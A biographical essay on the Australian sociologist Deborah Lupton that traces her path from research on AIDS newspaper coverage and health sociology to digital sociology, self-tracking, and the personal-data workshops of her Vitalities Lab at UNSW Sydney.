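# Deborah Lupton: a professional biography, from health sociology to digital sociology at UNSW Sydney

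## Training, research on AIDS in the news, and the first university posts

Deborah Lupton is an Australian sociologist who writes about health, the body, risk and digital technology. According to her staff profile, *Professor Deborah Lupton*, she holds a professorship at UNSW Sydney under the university's Strategic Hires and Retention Pathways (SHARP) scheme. She made her name in the 1990s with books on medicine, public health and AIDS. Many readers now know her for digital sociology, the study of how digital technologies shape social life and how sociologists use them.

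Those books belong to health sociology, also called medical sociology or the sociology of health and illness, which studies how social life shapes illness, medicine and public health. A health sociologist might ask why a patient with chest pain waited a week before seeing a doctor, or why one disease brings sympathy and another brings shame. Lupton works with what she usually calls sociocultural theory, a family of theories holding that bodies, risks and technologies get their meaning from language, culture and power. Someone who holds such a theory can accept that viruses exist while arguing that people learn about a virus through words, pictures and institutions, which affect whom they fear and how they respond. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences, in *Professor Deborah Lupton*, credits her with "foundational scholarship" in applying such theory to medicine and public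 health.

### Degrees

Lupton earned a Bachelor of Arts and a Bachelor of Letters at the Australian National University, then a Master of Public Health and a PhD at the University of Sydney. A directory entry, *Deborah Lupton FASSA*, lists these degrees without years. She recalls in Lupton, Schubert and colleagues' *Interview with Deborah Lupton* (2023) that her first degree was in sociology and English literature, with some human biology and biological anthropology. Two third-year subjects, Sociology of Health and Sociology of Everyday Life, set the direction of her career. "I just found them fascinating," she told UNSW in 2018, shortly before she joined the university.

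Most of her fellow master's students came from medicine, nursing and similar professions and wanted to move into public health. She learned epidemiology, biostatistics, health economics and health promotion, but she could not accept the course's assumption that "the public is ignorant" and needs education, motivation and persuasion. She had been reading Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who argued that modern power works largely by getting people to manage themselves, and public health seemed to her a good example of this.

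She stayed in the medical school for her doctorate, which she dates to the early 1990s. A 1992 paper from her research on AIDS lists the university's Department of Public Health as her address. Lupton, a graduate in sociology and literature, thus studied newspaper language in a department that trained health professionals, and she wrote the study partly for them.

### AIDS in the Australian press

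*From complacency to panic* (Lupton, 1992) reported a content analysis of all the Australian press articles mentioning AIDS from mid-1986 to mid-1988. In a content analysis, the researcher sorts a large body of text by topic and theme to establish what received attention and when. For her doctorate, Lupton also used discourse analysis, which involves reading more closely for the assumptions behind word choice, metaphor and repeated patterns of phrase.

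Her two-year period includes the most famous health advertisement in Australian history, the Grim Reaper. When Neal Blewett became federal health minister in March 1983, officials gave him two folders covering some 40 issues, and the mysterious condition that would become AIDS was well down the list, according to ANZSOG's *The AIDS Grim Reaper Campaign (A)* (2006). Four years later the government decided to extend its warning to heterosexuals. In March 1987, television viewers saw Death in smoke and rags, with a scythe in one hand and a bowling ball in the other, as Australian Queer Archives' *1987 The Grim Reaper* describes. The advertisement had "a very clear brief to scare the hell out of Australia", an advertising executive, Noel Magnus, told ANZSOG.

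Lupton found that at the start of the period she studied, newspapers treated AIDS as a risk only to homosexual men and people who injected drugs. By the end, they were publishing panic-stricken warnings that everyone was in danger. The press mostly supported the Grim Reaper campaign, but many articles exaggerated the threat or confused readers about it. She advised health educators that they needed to know what the papers were printing, because newspapers that supported a campaign could still muddle its message.

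The advertisement probably sped up a change that had already begun, rather than causing the panic. Lupton placed the turning point in late 1986 and early 1987, when city newspapers stopped writing about AIDS as the disease of a deviant "Other" and began to treat it as a disease of the heterosexual "Self". The same thing was happening abroad. In February 1987, *Time* magazine ran a cover story on how heterosexuals were coping with AIDS.

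Lupton published the full study as *Moral Threats and Dangerous Desires* (1994), which covers a longer period and describes three phases. The dominant story in the early 1980s was the "gay plague". Coverage in the late 1980s envisioned a catastrophe threatening everyone, and in the 1990s it became routine. Talking to UNSW many years later, she described the last phase a little differently, as the time when AIDS "became an illness of gay men again", and of injecting drug users. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since a disease is less newsworthy when it again seems to be other people's problem.

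In the opening chapter of *Moral Threats and Dangerous Desires*, Lupton says that newspapers look for drama, controversy and human interest because they have to attract readers, and that AIDS, as a fatal disease linked with sex and drugs, supplied all three. She then cites telephone surveys of 1,352 Sydney adults in 1988 and 1989 as evidence that the coverage reached people. More than nine in ten could recall, without prompting, a television programme or advertisement about AIDS, and about half could recall something in a newspaper or magazine. They best remembered stories about real people whose lives AIDS had affected.

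Lupton was careful to distinguish remembering a message from believing it. She cited work by the media scholar John Tulloch, who showed school students an episode of the television drama *A Country Practice* in which a girl contracts HIV from a shared needle. After watching, many of the students named needle sharing as a risk for the first time, but they interpreted the story according to what their own circles already thought about drugs. Lupton concluded that audiences do not simply absorb what producers intend. Her own study was meant to complement such audience research with a detailed record of the messages themselves, and it cannot show on its own what readers took from them.

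A study of language also cannot settle whether the reporting was right, which requires case numbers. In June 1990 Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who later wrote a book with Lupton, published a column in the *Sydney Morning Herald* titled *The AIDS myth that will not die* (1990). Introducing it for a later reprint, Chapman recalled that friends in infectious disease epidemiology had doubted forecasts of AIDS spreading rampantly through the whole population, but had worried about challenging the mood of the time. He met hostility from some AIDS activists and, 26 years later, thought he had got little wrong. If he was right, the return to a focus on particular groups was partly a factual correction, even where it brought back old prejudice, which Lupton's method is useful for detecting.

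She kept returning to the subject. A UNSW publication list includes a 1999 article on how the Australian press portrayed people with HIV and AIDS in the mid-1990s.

### Western Sydney, Charles Sturt and the journal *Health*

After her doctorate, Lupton got her first lectureship, teaching health communication in a school of communication and media studies. This was most likely her post in communication at the University of Western Sydney, the first in a list of her past jobs that UNSW printed in 2018. She then moved to Charles Sturt University, in country New South Wales, to work on the sociology of risk, and later directed its Centre for Cultural Risk Research. These moves can be dated roughly from her publications, which still listed her at the University of Sydney in 1992 and had her at Charles Sturt's Bathurst campus by 1999.

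In these years Lupton also helped to start *Health*, an interdisciplinary journal for the social study of health, illness and medicine, which first appeared in July 1997. Perry (2018), in *UC academic a global leader in sociology research*, describes her as a founding co-editor. Radley, Cheek and Ritter (2006) record in *The making of health* that the psychologist Alan Radley founded the journal with the publisher Sage in 1995. Lupton, Radley and Christian Ritter signed the opening editorial. They thought that health had become a goal in itself, which people pursued through diet, exercise and shopping, and not only through doctors. They wanted articles on health in this wider sense as well as on illness.

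In an early review for Times Higher Education, Elvidina Nabuco Adamson-Macedo, a health psychologist at the University of Wolverhampton, thought the journal was falling short of its aims. She wrote that most contributors still leaned towards illness and disease, that most of the articles were not interdisciplinary, and that the journal would have to improve both its theory and its empirical work. The editors eventually more or less agreed with her main point. Looking back over nine volumes in 2006, Radley and colleagues found comparatively little about health as distinct from illness. Their explanation was that health becomes "lifestyle" when it is separated from suffering and death, and that scholars of medicine find it rather empty. Lupton did not sign this retrospective; Julianne Cheek had become co-editor in 2002.

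### Medicine, public health and risk

Lupton's books of the 1990s widened the argument of her AIDS study. Newspapers had presented AIDS as a sign of depravity and, a few years later, as a danger to everyone, which suggested that the rest of medicine might be studied in the same way. *Medicine as Culture* (1994) surveys how people in western societies experience, perceive and socially construct medicine. "Construct" here means that medicine's categories and authority depend on shared habits of thought as well as on biology. The second edition (2003) has chapters on theory, the body, images of illness in elite and popular culture, lay views of disease, power between doctor and patient, and feminism.

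A paradox connects these topics. As the publisher's description of *Medicine as Culture* puts it, people have grown disillusioned with scientific medicine and the godlike doctor, yet they increasingly rely on medicine, even for social problems. Lupton looks for the explanation in what medicine means to people, rather than in whether treatments work, as a purely medical account would. The book became a standard text and reached a third edition in 2012. In an endorsement that booksellers print with it, Arthur Frank, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, commended its contrast between lay views of illness and medical power as "a useful beginning point" for courses. That seems fair, since the book is mainly a synthesis and well suited to students.

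In *The Imperative of Health* (1995), Lupton more pointedly criticises the profession in which she had trained. She argues that health has become a moral duty, and that a good citizen is now expected not only to see a doctor when ill but also to keep informed and work at becoming healthier still. She begins with history, borrowing from the sociologist David Armstrong a sequence of four regimes: quarantine, sanitary science, personal hygiene and, from the 1970s, a "new" public health concerned with social and environmental conditions. Lupton sides with historians who find old habits persisting in the new regime, rather than with older historians who described progress out of filth and superstition. Medieval towns expelled lepers, and during the plague of the fourteenth century people blamed Jews for spreading the disease and killed them in large numbers. On her account, moral judgement of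 the sick has run through public health for centuries, a theme also present in her AIDS study.

The book draws on governmentality, Foucault's term for governing that relies on people regulating themselves as much as on laws and inspectors. In a review for the Spanish journal *Athenea Digital*, Balasch (2007) stresses that Lupton abandons the usual picture of a state pressuring its citizens. Parents, teachers, journalists, support groups and community organisations, including some who see themselves as critics of the system, all promote the same ideal of the self-improving person. People do depart from this ideal, ignoring health advice because they are frustrated or resentful, or because something else gives them more pleasure.

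The review is sympathetic and doesn't raise the obvious objection, or any other. If following the advice shows that the power is working, and ignoring it shows only that the power has gaps, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. One way to address this is to ask people, as Lupton increasingly did. For *Food, the Body and the Self* (1996), she interviewed Australians about risky and healthy food while "mad cow disease" was in the news, and had participants write down their memories of eating. In the interview with Schubert and colleagues, she recalls that participants had a good deal to say about childhood and nostalgia, which health promotion leaflets would not lead one to expect.

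*Risk* (1999), a short book with later editions in 2013 and 2023, compares three theories of why modern people worry about danger the way they do. Lupton summarised the theories the same year in her *Introduction* to a collection on risk and sociocultural theory, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009.

- Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist, took what Lupton calls the "cultural/symbolic" approach. Every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and the ones it picks out reveal its moral boundaries and the people it is ready to blame.
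- The German sociologist Ulrich Beck described a "risk society", and the English sociologist Anthony Giddens took a similar view. Industrial progress now produces hazards of its own, such as pollution and nuclear accidents, and people who know this begin to doubt the experts and to question progress itself.
- Foucault's followers apply the idea of governmentality. Officials and experts sort populations by their level of risk, and those who learn that they are "at risk" take on the job of watching themselves.

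Theorists disagree about how real the dangers are. Beck thinks the hazards are real and growing, although people perceive them through culture. Douglas does not deny them, but asks why a society fixes on some and neglects others. For a strict follower of Foucault, a "risk" hardly exists until somebody has calculated it. Douglas's theory best explains the "gay plague" headlines in the AIDS coverage, which singled out a group and blamed it. Foucault's idea of governmentality suits the Grim Reaper advertisement, which made viewers responsible for their own conduct. Beck's theory is less useful for explaining a virus that industry did not produce, though he would have recognised the public's uncertainty about which experts to believe.

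Most of her other books from this period were collaborations. She wrote *The Fight for Public Health* (1994), on how to argue for public health through the media, with Simon Chapman, and *The New Public Health* (1996) with Alan Petersen. She and John Tulloch, whose work on school audiences she had cited in the AIDS study, wrote *Television, AIDS and Risk* (1997) and later *Risk and Everyday Life* (2003). *Constructing Fatherhood* (1997), written with Lesley Barclay, and *The Emotional Self* (1998), which she wrote alone, applied the same theoretical interests to family life and emotion. Not counting later editions, UNSW lists eleven books by her from 1994 to 2003, including the food book and the first editions of *Medicine as Culture* and *Risk*.

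### "Panic computing"

In *Panic computing* (1994), Lupton argued that calling harmful computer code a "virus" brought with it ideas about invasion, contamination and sexual morality from the AIDS epidemic. In the early 1990s, such code spread on the floppy disks people used to exchange programs and files. Writers of the time warned computer users to check where a disk had been before inserting it, much as health campaigns told people to ask about a partner's past. Popular and medical writers had also begun to describe the immune system as an information-processing network. Lupton called this two-way borrowing a "symbiotic metaphorical relationship between computers and humans".

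The article is based on texts, so it offers little evidence of whether ordinary users felt this dread when they used their computers. Later historians have supported its larger claim, however. *Bugs* (McKinney and Mulvin, 2019) documents how computer experts, activists and artists in the 1990s relied on viral analogies honed in the AIDS crisis. Lupton went on to a project about how people fitted personal computers into their work and homes. She told Schubert and colleagues that the term "digital sociology" was not yet in use, and that the words in the 1990s were "cyberspace" and "cyberbodies".

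## Return to academic work and the turn to digital sociology at Sydney and Canberra

In 2004 Lupton and Wendy Seymour published an article on how people with disabilities used computers, which continued Lupton's early research on personal computing. She told Schubert and colleagues that she left the university entirely from 2005 to 2010 to raise her children, and returned to academic work in 2011.

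She gave these dates from memory, and they may be off by a year or so. In the same interview she dated *Food, the Body and the Self*, published in 1996, to 1997 or 1998. Her output does fit a long gap, however, since she had published eleven books by 2003 and the author's note to a September 2012 blog post (Lupton, 2012) puts her total at only twelve.

She was away while much of today's internet took shape. According to her textbook *Digital Sociology* (2015), YouTube launched in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, smartphones went on sale in 2007, and Instagram and tablet computers followed in 2010. When she came back, health promoters were using apps and wearable devices, and people were searching Google for medical information and comparing experiences in online forums. She remembers thinking, "Wow, this is interesting!"

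### The University of Sydney and *Fat*

By September 2012 Lupton had returned to the University of Sydney, where she had earned her doctorate in the medical school, to work in the Department of Sociology and Social Policy. The exact start date of this appointment is unclear. A biographical note from Technology and Society gives her title as Senior Principal Research Fellow (Professor).

Lupton's new interest in digital media soon overlapped with her earlier work on risky food and illnesses that bring shame. Governments and health agencies had been warning of an obesity epidemic since the late 1990s. In *Fat* (2013), she examined how people talked about the "obesity crisis" and what they took fat bodies to mean. Lupton thought many people saw a large body as a sign of guilt and greed, much as newspapers had once presented AIDS as a sign of depravity.

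Alongside this work she began to study how apps, websites and social media depicted bodies, from the very thin bodies associated with strict dieting to very large ones. This connects fairly directly to her older research. In the 1990s, health promoters told people what they should eat, and people can now record what they eat in an app and show others the results on social media. Lupton does not regard all of this as harmful. She told Schubert and colleagues that people with eating disorders gather under Twitter hashtags that promote extreme dieting, but often find help and support there too.

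### *This Sociological Life*

Lupton started her blog, *This Sociological Life*, in 2012, after writing an article for The Conversation, a website where academics address the general public. More than 500 people read the article within a few hours, and it had over 2,000 views a couple of days later. Lupton recounts that she was amazed, because her books and journal articles had taken months or years to appear and responses took even longer. She set up the blog to write for the public on her own terms.

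She then joined Twitter, which she had thought of as a place for celebrities and politicians. According to a tool that measured the spread of tweets, hers reached up to 80,000 accounts on some days, though surely far fewer people read them. She also made Pinterest boards of research images, a weekly newsletter called *Health & Society* and an app that explained key concepts in medical sociology. She admitted that all this took time from her other academic work, but she thought the readers and research material it brought her were worth the effort.

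Lupton also used the blog to try out material for her books. In July 2014 she posted part of the introduction to *Digital Sociology*, and the sociologist Mark Carrigan recommended it to his readers in *The emergence of digital sociology* (2014). Later that month she explained on the blog why she preferred the term "self-tracking" to "the quantified self" for her next book. By 2023 the site had received more than half a million visits.

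### What digital sociology consists of

Goldsmiths, in London, had already set up the first master's degree in digital sociology when Lupton opened the first session on the subject at the Australian Sociological Association's conference in November 2013. An account of that conference on Carrigan's blog, *Guest Post* (2013), describes her as "instrumental in developing ideas around digital sociology in Australia".

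One of her contributions was to define what the field covers, which she did in a post for LSE that named four activities. Digital sociologists use blogs, social media and similar tools professionally, to build networks, publicise research and teach. They study how other people use digital media, and how this shapes their sense of self, their bodies and their relationships. They analyse digital data, by counting or by close reading. They also examine digital media critically, using social and cultural theory. The list is unusual in including sociologists' own use of digital media alongside other people's, and *Digital Sociology* accordingly has a chapter on "the digitised academic" and an appendix on a survey of how academics use social media.

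Scholars date the book to either 2014 or 2015. Lupton and the publisher, Routledge, both give 2015, but the book's Library of Congress catalogue number dates from 2014.

Lupton argues that family life, work, education and illness all now involve digital technology, so sociology should make the study of it "central to its very remit" and not only a new specialism. She anticipates an objection from people who avoid digital devices, and replies that cameras still film them in the street, their friends may upload photographs of them, and shops and government agencies keep digital records of what they do.

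Lupton also responds to Mike Savage and Roger Burrows, who warned in 2007 of a "coming crisis" for empirical sociology because companies and other organisations were collecting social data on a scale that no university department could match. She instead sees an opportunity, because sociologists have long studied inequality, identity and power, and these need to be studied in a digital society too.

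Digital technology could be "involved in everything" sociologists study without being "central" to sociology. Nearly everything they study also involves money, but few sociologists would rebuild the discipline around it. Lupton has since moved closer to this view. She told Schubert and colleagues that digital sociologists sometimes focus too much on the digital, and gave the example of cyclists who record their rides. The ride produces data, but it also involves a bicycle, traffic, other people's dogs and polluted air.

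She looked back at the field in *Presente y futuro de la sociología digital* (Lupton, Fuentes and García Mingo), an interview published in July 2023. She still defined digital sociology much as she had before, as applying sociology's concepts, theories and methods to the social side of digital technologies, old and new. When the interviewers asked what had changed since the book, she mentioned TikTok, internet-connected "smart" devices, new robots, more sophisticated chatbots and software that makes decisions. She added that digital devices had been a lifeline for many people during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

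Her list of the main debates was darker, and included misinformation, the spread of violent language and conspiracy theories through social media, the corporate profits behind them, and the use of automated decisions in welfare, policing and education. She thought researchers could study such things with established sociological methods, or with pencil and paper, and needed special technical skills only if they wanted to do computational analysis.

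### The move to Canberra and the study of self-tracking

Lupton still gave Sydney as her address on her conference paper of 27 November 2013, *Digital Sociology: Beyond the Digital to the Sociological*. Early in 2014 she moved to the University of Canberra as Centenary Research Professor in the News & Media Research Centre, part of the Faculty of Arts and Design. She also directed the university's Smart Technology Living Lab. Her profile from these years, *Deborah Lupton FASSA*, describes all her interests at the time, including digital health, food cultures and the surveillance of children, as aspects of digital sociology.

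Another was self-tracking, the practice of recording details of one's own body or habits, often with an app or a wearable device. Lupton became curious about it when she read a news story that mentioned the Quantified Self movement. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, two editors at *Wired* magazine, had started the movement in 2007, and its website offered "self-knowledge through numbers". Lupton (2013) reported in *Understanding the Human Machine* that the movement had over 130 groups in 34 countries by 2013. Many held regular meetings where members showed each other what they had been tracking.

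*The Quantified Self* (2016) covers a wider group of people than this movement. Lupton counts as self-trackers all those who knowingly collect information about themselves, review it and consider applying it to their lives, even if they only keep a paper diary. She does not count the records that a phone company keeps of its customers' movements, because the customers cannot see them and may not know that they exist. She calls this kind of recording "tracking of the self by others".

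Some people track themselves to have a record to remember their lives by, or because they are curious about patterns in their habits. Others have a goal, such as sleeping better, losing weight or getting more work done. Lupton finds a social reason behind these personal ones, the duty of self-improvement that she discussed in *The Imperative of Health*. Tracking also offers a feeling of control in an uncertain world, and many trackers trust the numbers more than their own sensations.

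The feeling of control does not always last. ReviseSociology's *The Quantified Self by Deborah Lupton* (2018), a set of chapter notes for sociology students, includes her examples of people who gave up self-tracking. Some said the data had taken over their lives and drowned out their intuition. Others noticed that they were happy only when their numbers were going up.

Lupton drew on app descriptions, product reviews, news reports, blogs, social media and other researchers' studies. These sources suit a book about the ideas surrounding self-tracking, but enthusiasts and companies write much of this material, so it can be less informative about people who wear a fitness band for a few weeks and then stop.

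### Five modes of self-tracking

The most widely useful part of the book is probably a classification that Lupton had published two years earlier in *Self-Tracking Modes* (2014). She saw that tracking had spread from hobbyists to employers, insurers and other institutions, and she distinguished five modes by who wants the data and how much choice the tracker has.

- In private self-tracking, people collect data for their own purposes, as when a poor sleeper keeps a record of his nights to look for a pattern.
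- In communal self-tracking, they choose to share the data with others. Members of the Quantified Self groups do this, and so do people who pool environmental measurements for a citizen science project.
- Pushed self-tracking starts with encouragement from someone else. An employer might offer cheaper health insurance to staff who join a wellness programme and upload their activity data.
- Imposed self-tracking leaves little or no choice. Letizia Zampino, who reviewed the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza* in 2018, mentions its use in drug programmes, family law and some workplaces.
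- In exploited self-tracking, others turn the data to their own use, as when a company sells its customers' fitness records to a data-mining firm.

Lupton acknowledges that the modes overlap. The wellness programme is nominally voluntary, but an employee who cannot afford the full price of insurance has little more choice than one whose manager orders them to take part.

Carrigan liked the classification, and in *The five modes of self-tracking* (2014) he suggested also asking whether private and communal tracking make pushed and imposed tracking seem normal. He was not convinced by exploited self-tracking, though he did not say why. One good reason would be that the other four modes describe how a person comes to track, whereas exploitation describes what someone else later does with the data. A company can exploit a hobbyist's records as easily as an employee's. Lupton does not seem to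 have replied, and she kept the category in the book. She could have dropped it without much loss, because her argument about profit applies to data from every mode.

### Who profits from the data

That argument starts from the difference between a paper diary, which stays with its owner, and an app, which usually sends its records to a company's servers. The developer can then analyse or sell the records, which may end up being used by data-mining firms, insurers, employers, government agencies or criminals who steal them. The people who produced the data receive no money for them, so Lupton regards producing them as unpaid work and therefore as exploitation.

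She calls such data "lively", a term she took from Savage and extended. Personal data are about people's lives, and they have a kind of social life of their own because they circulate and serve purposes nobody had in mind when recording them. They also affect lives, for example when an insurer uses them to set a premium, and they provide some people with a livelihood.

Lupton argues that users often do not know what data a company holds, where it keeps them or who else sees them, so they can hardly judge whether they are getting a good bargain. This is a better reply than the point about unpaid work to a defender of the industry, who could say that users get an app they like at little or no cost and that most would accept the bargain again. Doreen Thierauf, in BSLS's *Lupton, Deborah, The Quantified Self*, highlights Lupton's warning of a new "digital divide" between the few institutions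 that control personal data and the many people who cannot access their own.

Thierauf admired the book but thought it might soon be out of date, since the research dated from 2015 and some of the trends it described as possible had already happened by 2017. In 2018 ReviseSociology pointed out that Lupton's passage on companies that fail to explain how they use data predated the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

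Gabi Schaffzin, then a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, made more basic criticisms in Cyborgology's *Book Review* (2017). He found the book broad rather than deep, with 302 bibliography entries for 147 pages of text, and recommended it mainly to newcomers. He thought Lupton had underrated communal tracking, which he considered the normal condition of the quantified self. Companies need data from many people to produce the averages and rankings against which users measure themselves. He also complained that she never asks what the data consist of. A Fitbit may count a step differently from an Apple Watch, and only the manufacturers know how each device counts.

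The complaint about communal tracking depends partly on definitions, because Lupton uses the term only for sharing that people agree to. The complaint about steps is harder to answer, because if nobody outside the company knows how a device counts them, giving people access to their own data, as many reformers want, would give them less than it seems to.

### Critical digital health studies

Lupton had raised some of the questions that Schaffzin found missing from the book in an article published a year before his review, *Towards critical digital health studies* (2016). Since 2014 she had been calling for a field of this name, in which researchers would ask who gains, who loses and what people experience when health care and self-care move to digital devices. She wrote the article for the twentieth anniversary volume of *Health*, the journal she had helped to start, and in it she reviewed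 what the journal had published on digital technology.

Most of the articles she found were about what people said to each other online. The earliest article on internet forums, from 2000, was about support groups where menopausal women shared information and challenged their doctors. Lupton valued such studies, especially for showing how forums help marginalised people find each other, but she thought researchers had kept asking the same kind of question while the technology changed. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Wikipedia had "barely rated a mention" in the journal. More than 100,000 health and medical apps were on the market, and very few social scientists had studied what they contained or how people used them.

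A single journal is a small sample, and Lupton acknowledged that researchers had studied telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance, much more thoroughly elsewhere. But she believed that the social sciences in general had neglected newer technologies, and her programme for correcting this has four themes.

| Theme | What Lupton wanted researchers to ask |
|---|---|
| Devices and software | What can the devices do, what data do they generate, and how do the people who make and sell them think? |
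| Data materialisations | How do people turn data into graphs, images or solid objects? |
| Data practices | How do people make sense of the data and use them, and how do the data affect their work, their opportunities and their dealings with doctors? |
| Data mobilities | Where do the data travel, who reuses them, and how secure and private are they? |

This was a considerable change from her work of the 1990s, when she mostly studied words and pictures. She now wanted researchers to watch what people do with a device, including how they hold or wear it and when they give it up. She recommended explaining what they saw through sociomaterialism, which treats people and technologies as acting together. She also kept her older method, since an app, like a newspaper article, carries unspoken assumptions about what is normal that a researcher can identify.

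One such assumption is that every user has the same kind of body and the same idea of health. Lupton cited research by Michael Christie and Helen Verran with Aboriginal people in remote Australia, whose understanding of the body and disease differs greatly from the one in health apps made for mainstream white Australians. She noted that few other researchers had examined such cultural differences.

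Lupton wrote a book on the subject, *Digital Health: Critical and Cross-disciplinary Perspectives*, which Health Voices' *Posts by Deborah Lupton* dates to 2017 and Seriously Social's *Deborah Lupton* to 2018. The subtitle fits the article, in which she had urged health sociologists to borrow from internet studies, software studies and geography. Around the same time she published the collections *Digitised Health, Medicine and Risk* (2016) and *Self-Tracking, Health and Medicine* (2017). With Inger Mewburn and Pat Thomson she also edited *The Digital Academic* (2017), on the professional use of digital media, which had drawn her to blogging five years earlier.

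## The UNSW professorship, the Vitalities Lab and honours

In February 2019 Lupton left Canberra for UNSW Sydney, which had been recruiting senior researchers from around the world for three years. UNSW (2016) had announced plans to hire up to 130 leading or rising researchers and take on 500 new doctoral students as part of a ten-year strategy to rank among the world's top 50 universities. It planned to spend $3 billion over the decade, up to 60 per cent of it on people.

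Under this strategy, the SHARP scheme recruits established research leaders. According to UNSW's *Strategic Hires and Retention Pathways (SHARP)*, the university expects them to produce more highly cited publications and to win it a larger share of research funding. Most of the people on its list are scientists, engineers and medical researchers, including Fraser Stoddart, a winner of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lupton's entry begins by calling her one of the most highly cited social scientists in the world, which plainly fits the scheme's aims. Another sociologist of health, Tim Rhodes, who studies drug use and viral hepatitis, had joined through the scheme before her, in January 2018.

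Lupton works across two UNSW centres, the Centre for Social Research in Health and the Social Policy Research Centre. Carla Treloar, who directed the health centre at the time, called her expertise "an excellent strategic fit". The university expected her to work with its law faculty on data justice, with its medical faculty on big data, and with the Black Dog Institute, which researches mental health.

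UNSW announced the appointment in late 2018 and gave Lupton two research programmes to lead. One, Critical Digital Health Studies, was named after the field she had been calling for since 2014. It would cover everyday habits such as searching Google for medical information, and also My Health Record, the Australian government's online patient record. Her research so far had found that people started with Google but still wanted to trust their doctor. They thought the government was incompetent at introducing software and did not trust it with My Health Record.

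The other programme, Living Data, would study what people do with the data from self-tracking apps and other devices, and what frustrates them about it. Australians had recently lived through the "robodebt" scandal, in which an inaccurate automated system treated welfare recipients unfairly, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. Even so, Lupton said, the average Australian "tends not to be concerned" about where personal data may go, a firm opinion that her later studies complicate considerably.

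### The Vitalities Lab

UNSW encouraged Lupton to set up a research team, the Vitalities Lab, as part of her appointment. She explained the name in Lupton, Hanckel and Kashef's *In-conversation about digital health and Data Selves* (2019), the edited transcript of a talk at King's College London four months after she started. "Vitalities" refers partly to the "lively data" she had described in her work on self-tracking, and partly to vital materialism, a philosophy which holds that things, as well as people, can affect events.

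The lab works from a more-than-human perspective, which treats people as always bound up with things, technologies, animals and places, and studies them together. UNSW's *Vitalities Lab* lists the questions its researchers ask, such as what people become able to do when they take up a digital or medical technology, which groups benefit most, and who may be harmed. The lab began with four streams of research: the two programmes announced in 2018, digital food cultures, and new research methods.

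The lab's methods are its most distinctive feature. Lupton told her audience in London that people find it hard to talk about their dealings with digital data in an interview because the experiences are so mundane, so she approaches them indirectly. In story completion, for example, the researcher writes the opening of a story and participants finish it, which lets them give a character worries they might not report as their own. Other participants draw, write letters or make zines, which are small handmade magazines.

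Lupton calls this approach "post-qualitative". It assumes that researchers help to produce their data rather than just gather them. That was much less true of her doctoral research, because the 1980s AIDS headlines she studied existed independently of her work.

The lab has worked in small teams. Marianne Clark was a postdoctoral fellow there, according to the author notes on The Portobello Bookshop's *Ash Watson* page. Ash Watson, also at UNSW, has been Lupton's most frequent co-author in these years.

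### The "Living with Personal Data" workshops

One of their joint projects, "Living with Personal Data", shows how the methods work in practice. Lupton led it with Mike Michael of the University of Exeter, and the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency, funded it. *The presence and perceptibility of personal digital data* (Watson, Lupton and Michael, 2022) describes the first phase, in which 30 people in Sydney gave the researchers video tours of their homes. The participants then drew maps of their digital devices and the data flowing out of them, so that they could see and discuss these usually invisible flows.

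*Data Feelings* (Watson and Lupton, 2026) reports on the second phase, a series of workshops held over Zoom in 2021 because of the pandemic. A research company recruited 59 people aged 14 to 77 from across Australia. There were 31 women and 27 men, and one person preferred not to say. Nineteen of the 59 lived outside the big cities. Watson and Lupton divided the participants into four age groups and ran two workshops of six to eight people for each group. Participants first spent a minute writing down what "data" and "personal data" meant to them. After discussing this, they had about ten minutes for a creative task, which they then discussed with the group.

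The article describes three of the workshops, with 21 participants in all, and each had a different task.

| Age group | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 20 | 7 | Compile a profile of yourself from data generated in the past week, as an algorithm would |
| 21 to 34 | 8 | Write a love letter or a break-up letter to your data |
| 35 to 54 | 6 | Invent a new way to keep digital memories for the future |

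Hardly anyone was simply for or against the collection of their data. Luca, a 25-year-old engineer, began his letter by thanking his data for making shopping and finding his way easier, then complained that companies passed the data on under jargon-filled terms and conditions. Lauren, 29, modelled hers on the poem in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. She hated that her data could always find her, but also wrote, "I hate that I don't hate you at all".

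People worried most about what a particular detail could reveal and to whom. They thought shopping and fitness records fairly unimportant, but they cared more about location. Jade, a 19-year-old student, said it made no difference whether anyone knew she was eating sushi or pasta, "but it does matter where I am and who knows". Yet location was also the data people were most willing to share. Erin, a lawyer in a remote area, let selected people follow her phone when she went into the bush, in case she needed to be found. Lauren's female friends did the same for each other when they went on dates.

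The youngest group also discussed parents who constantly check where their children are. These participants understood the safety reasons but described friends who had had bad experiences. Older participants talked more about companies and governments. Rob, a 48-year-old carer, disliked the thought of TikTok sending his data abroad and doubted that the Australian government could protect it.

The workshops themselves probably produced some of this ambivalence. Asking one group to write a love letter or a break-up letter invited strong feelings, and when that group's discussion turned negative, the convenor asked whether anyone had something positive to say. The age groups are also hard to compare because each did a different task. This would not trouble Watson and Lupton much, since they think participants and researchers make all research together. They weren't trying to measure how common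 an opinion is, and 21 people would be too few for that. The workshops are better evidence of how people reason about their data, and the distinction between shopping and location is convincing because it came up in more than one group.

It also suggests that Lupton's 2018 remark was incomplete. People who seem not to care about "personal data" in general may care a great deal about certain people having certain kinds of data.

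### *Data Selves* and the more-than-human perspective

Lupton had set out the theory behind these workshops in *Data Selves* (2019). In her earlier writing on self-tracking, she drew heavily on Foucault and asked who persuades people to monitor themselves and who profits. In *Data Selves* she adds ideas from feminist philosophers such as Karen Barad, Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti. Their central claim is that the ability to act arises when people come together with other people and things, rather than belonging to a person alone, and that it changes as the combination changes. Lupton notes that Indigenous philosophies have long held similar views about people, land and other living creatures.

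Erin, for example, can walk alone in remote bush with less fear because of a phone, an app, a stream of location data and a friend who checks it. None of these would make her safer without the others. The same data would put her in danger if a violent former partner got hold of them. A researcher who looked only at Erin's opinions about privacy, or only at the company behind the app, would miss most of this.

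Lupton also complains that phrases such as "big data" and "data tsunami" make people forget that much of this information is about somebody's body, habits and relationships. She therefore proposes treating personal data as a kind of "human remains", rather like the body parts that people donate or sell. Anyone who wanted to use or profit from the data would then face ethical questions like those raised by a tissue sample.

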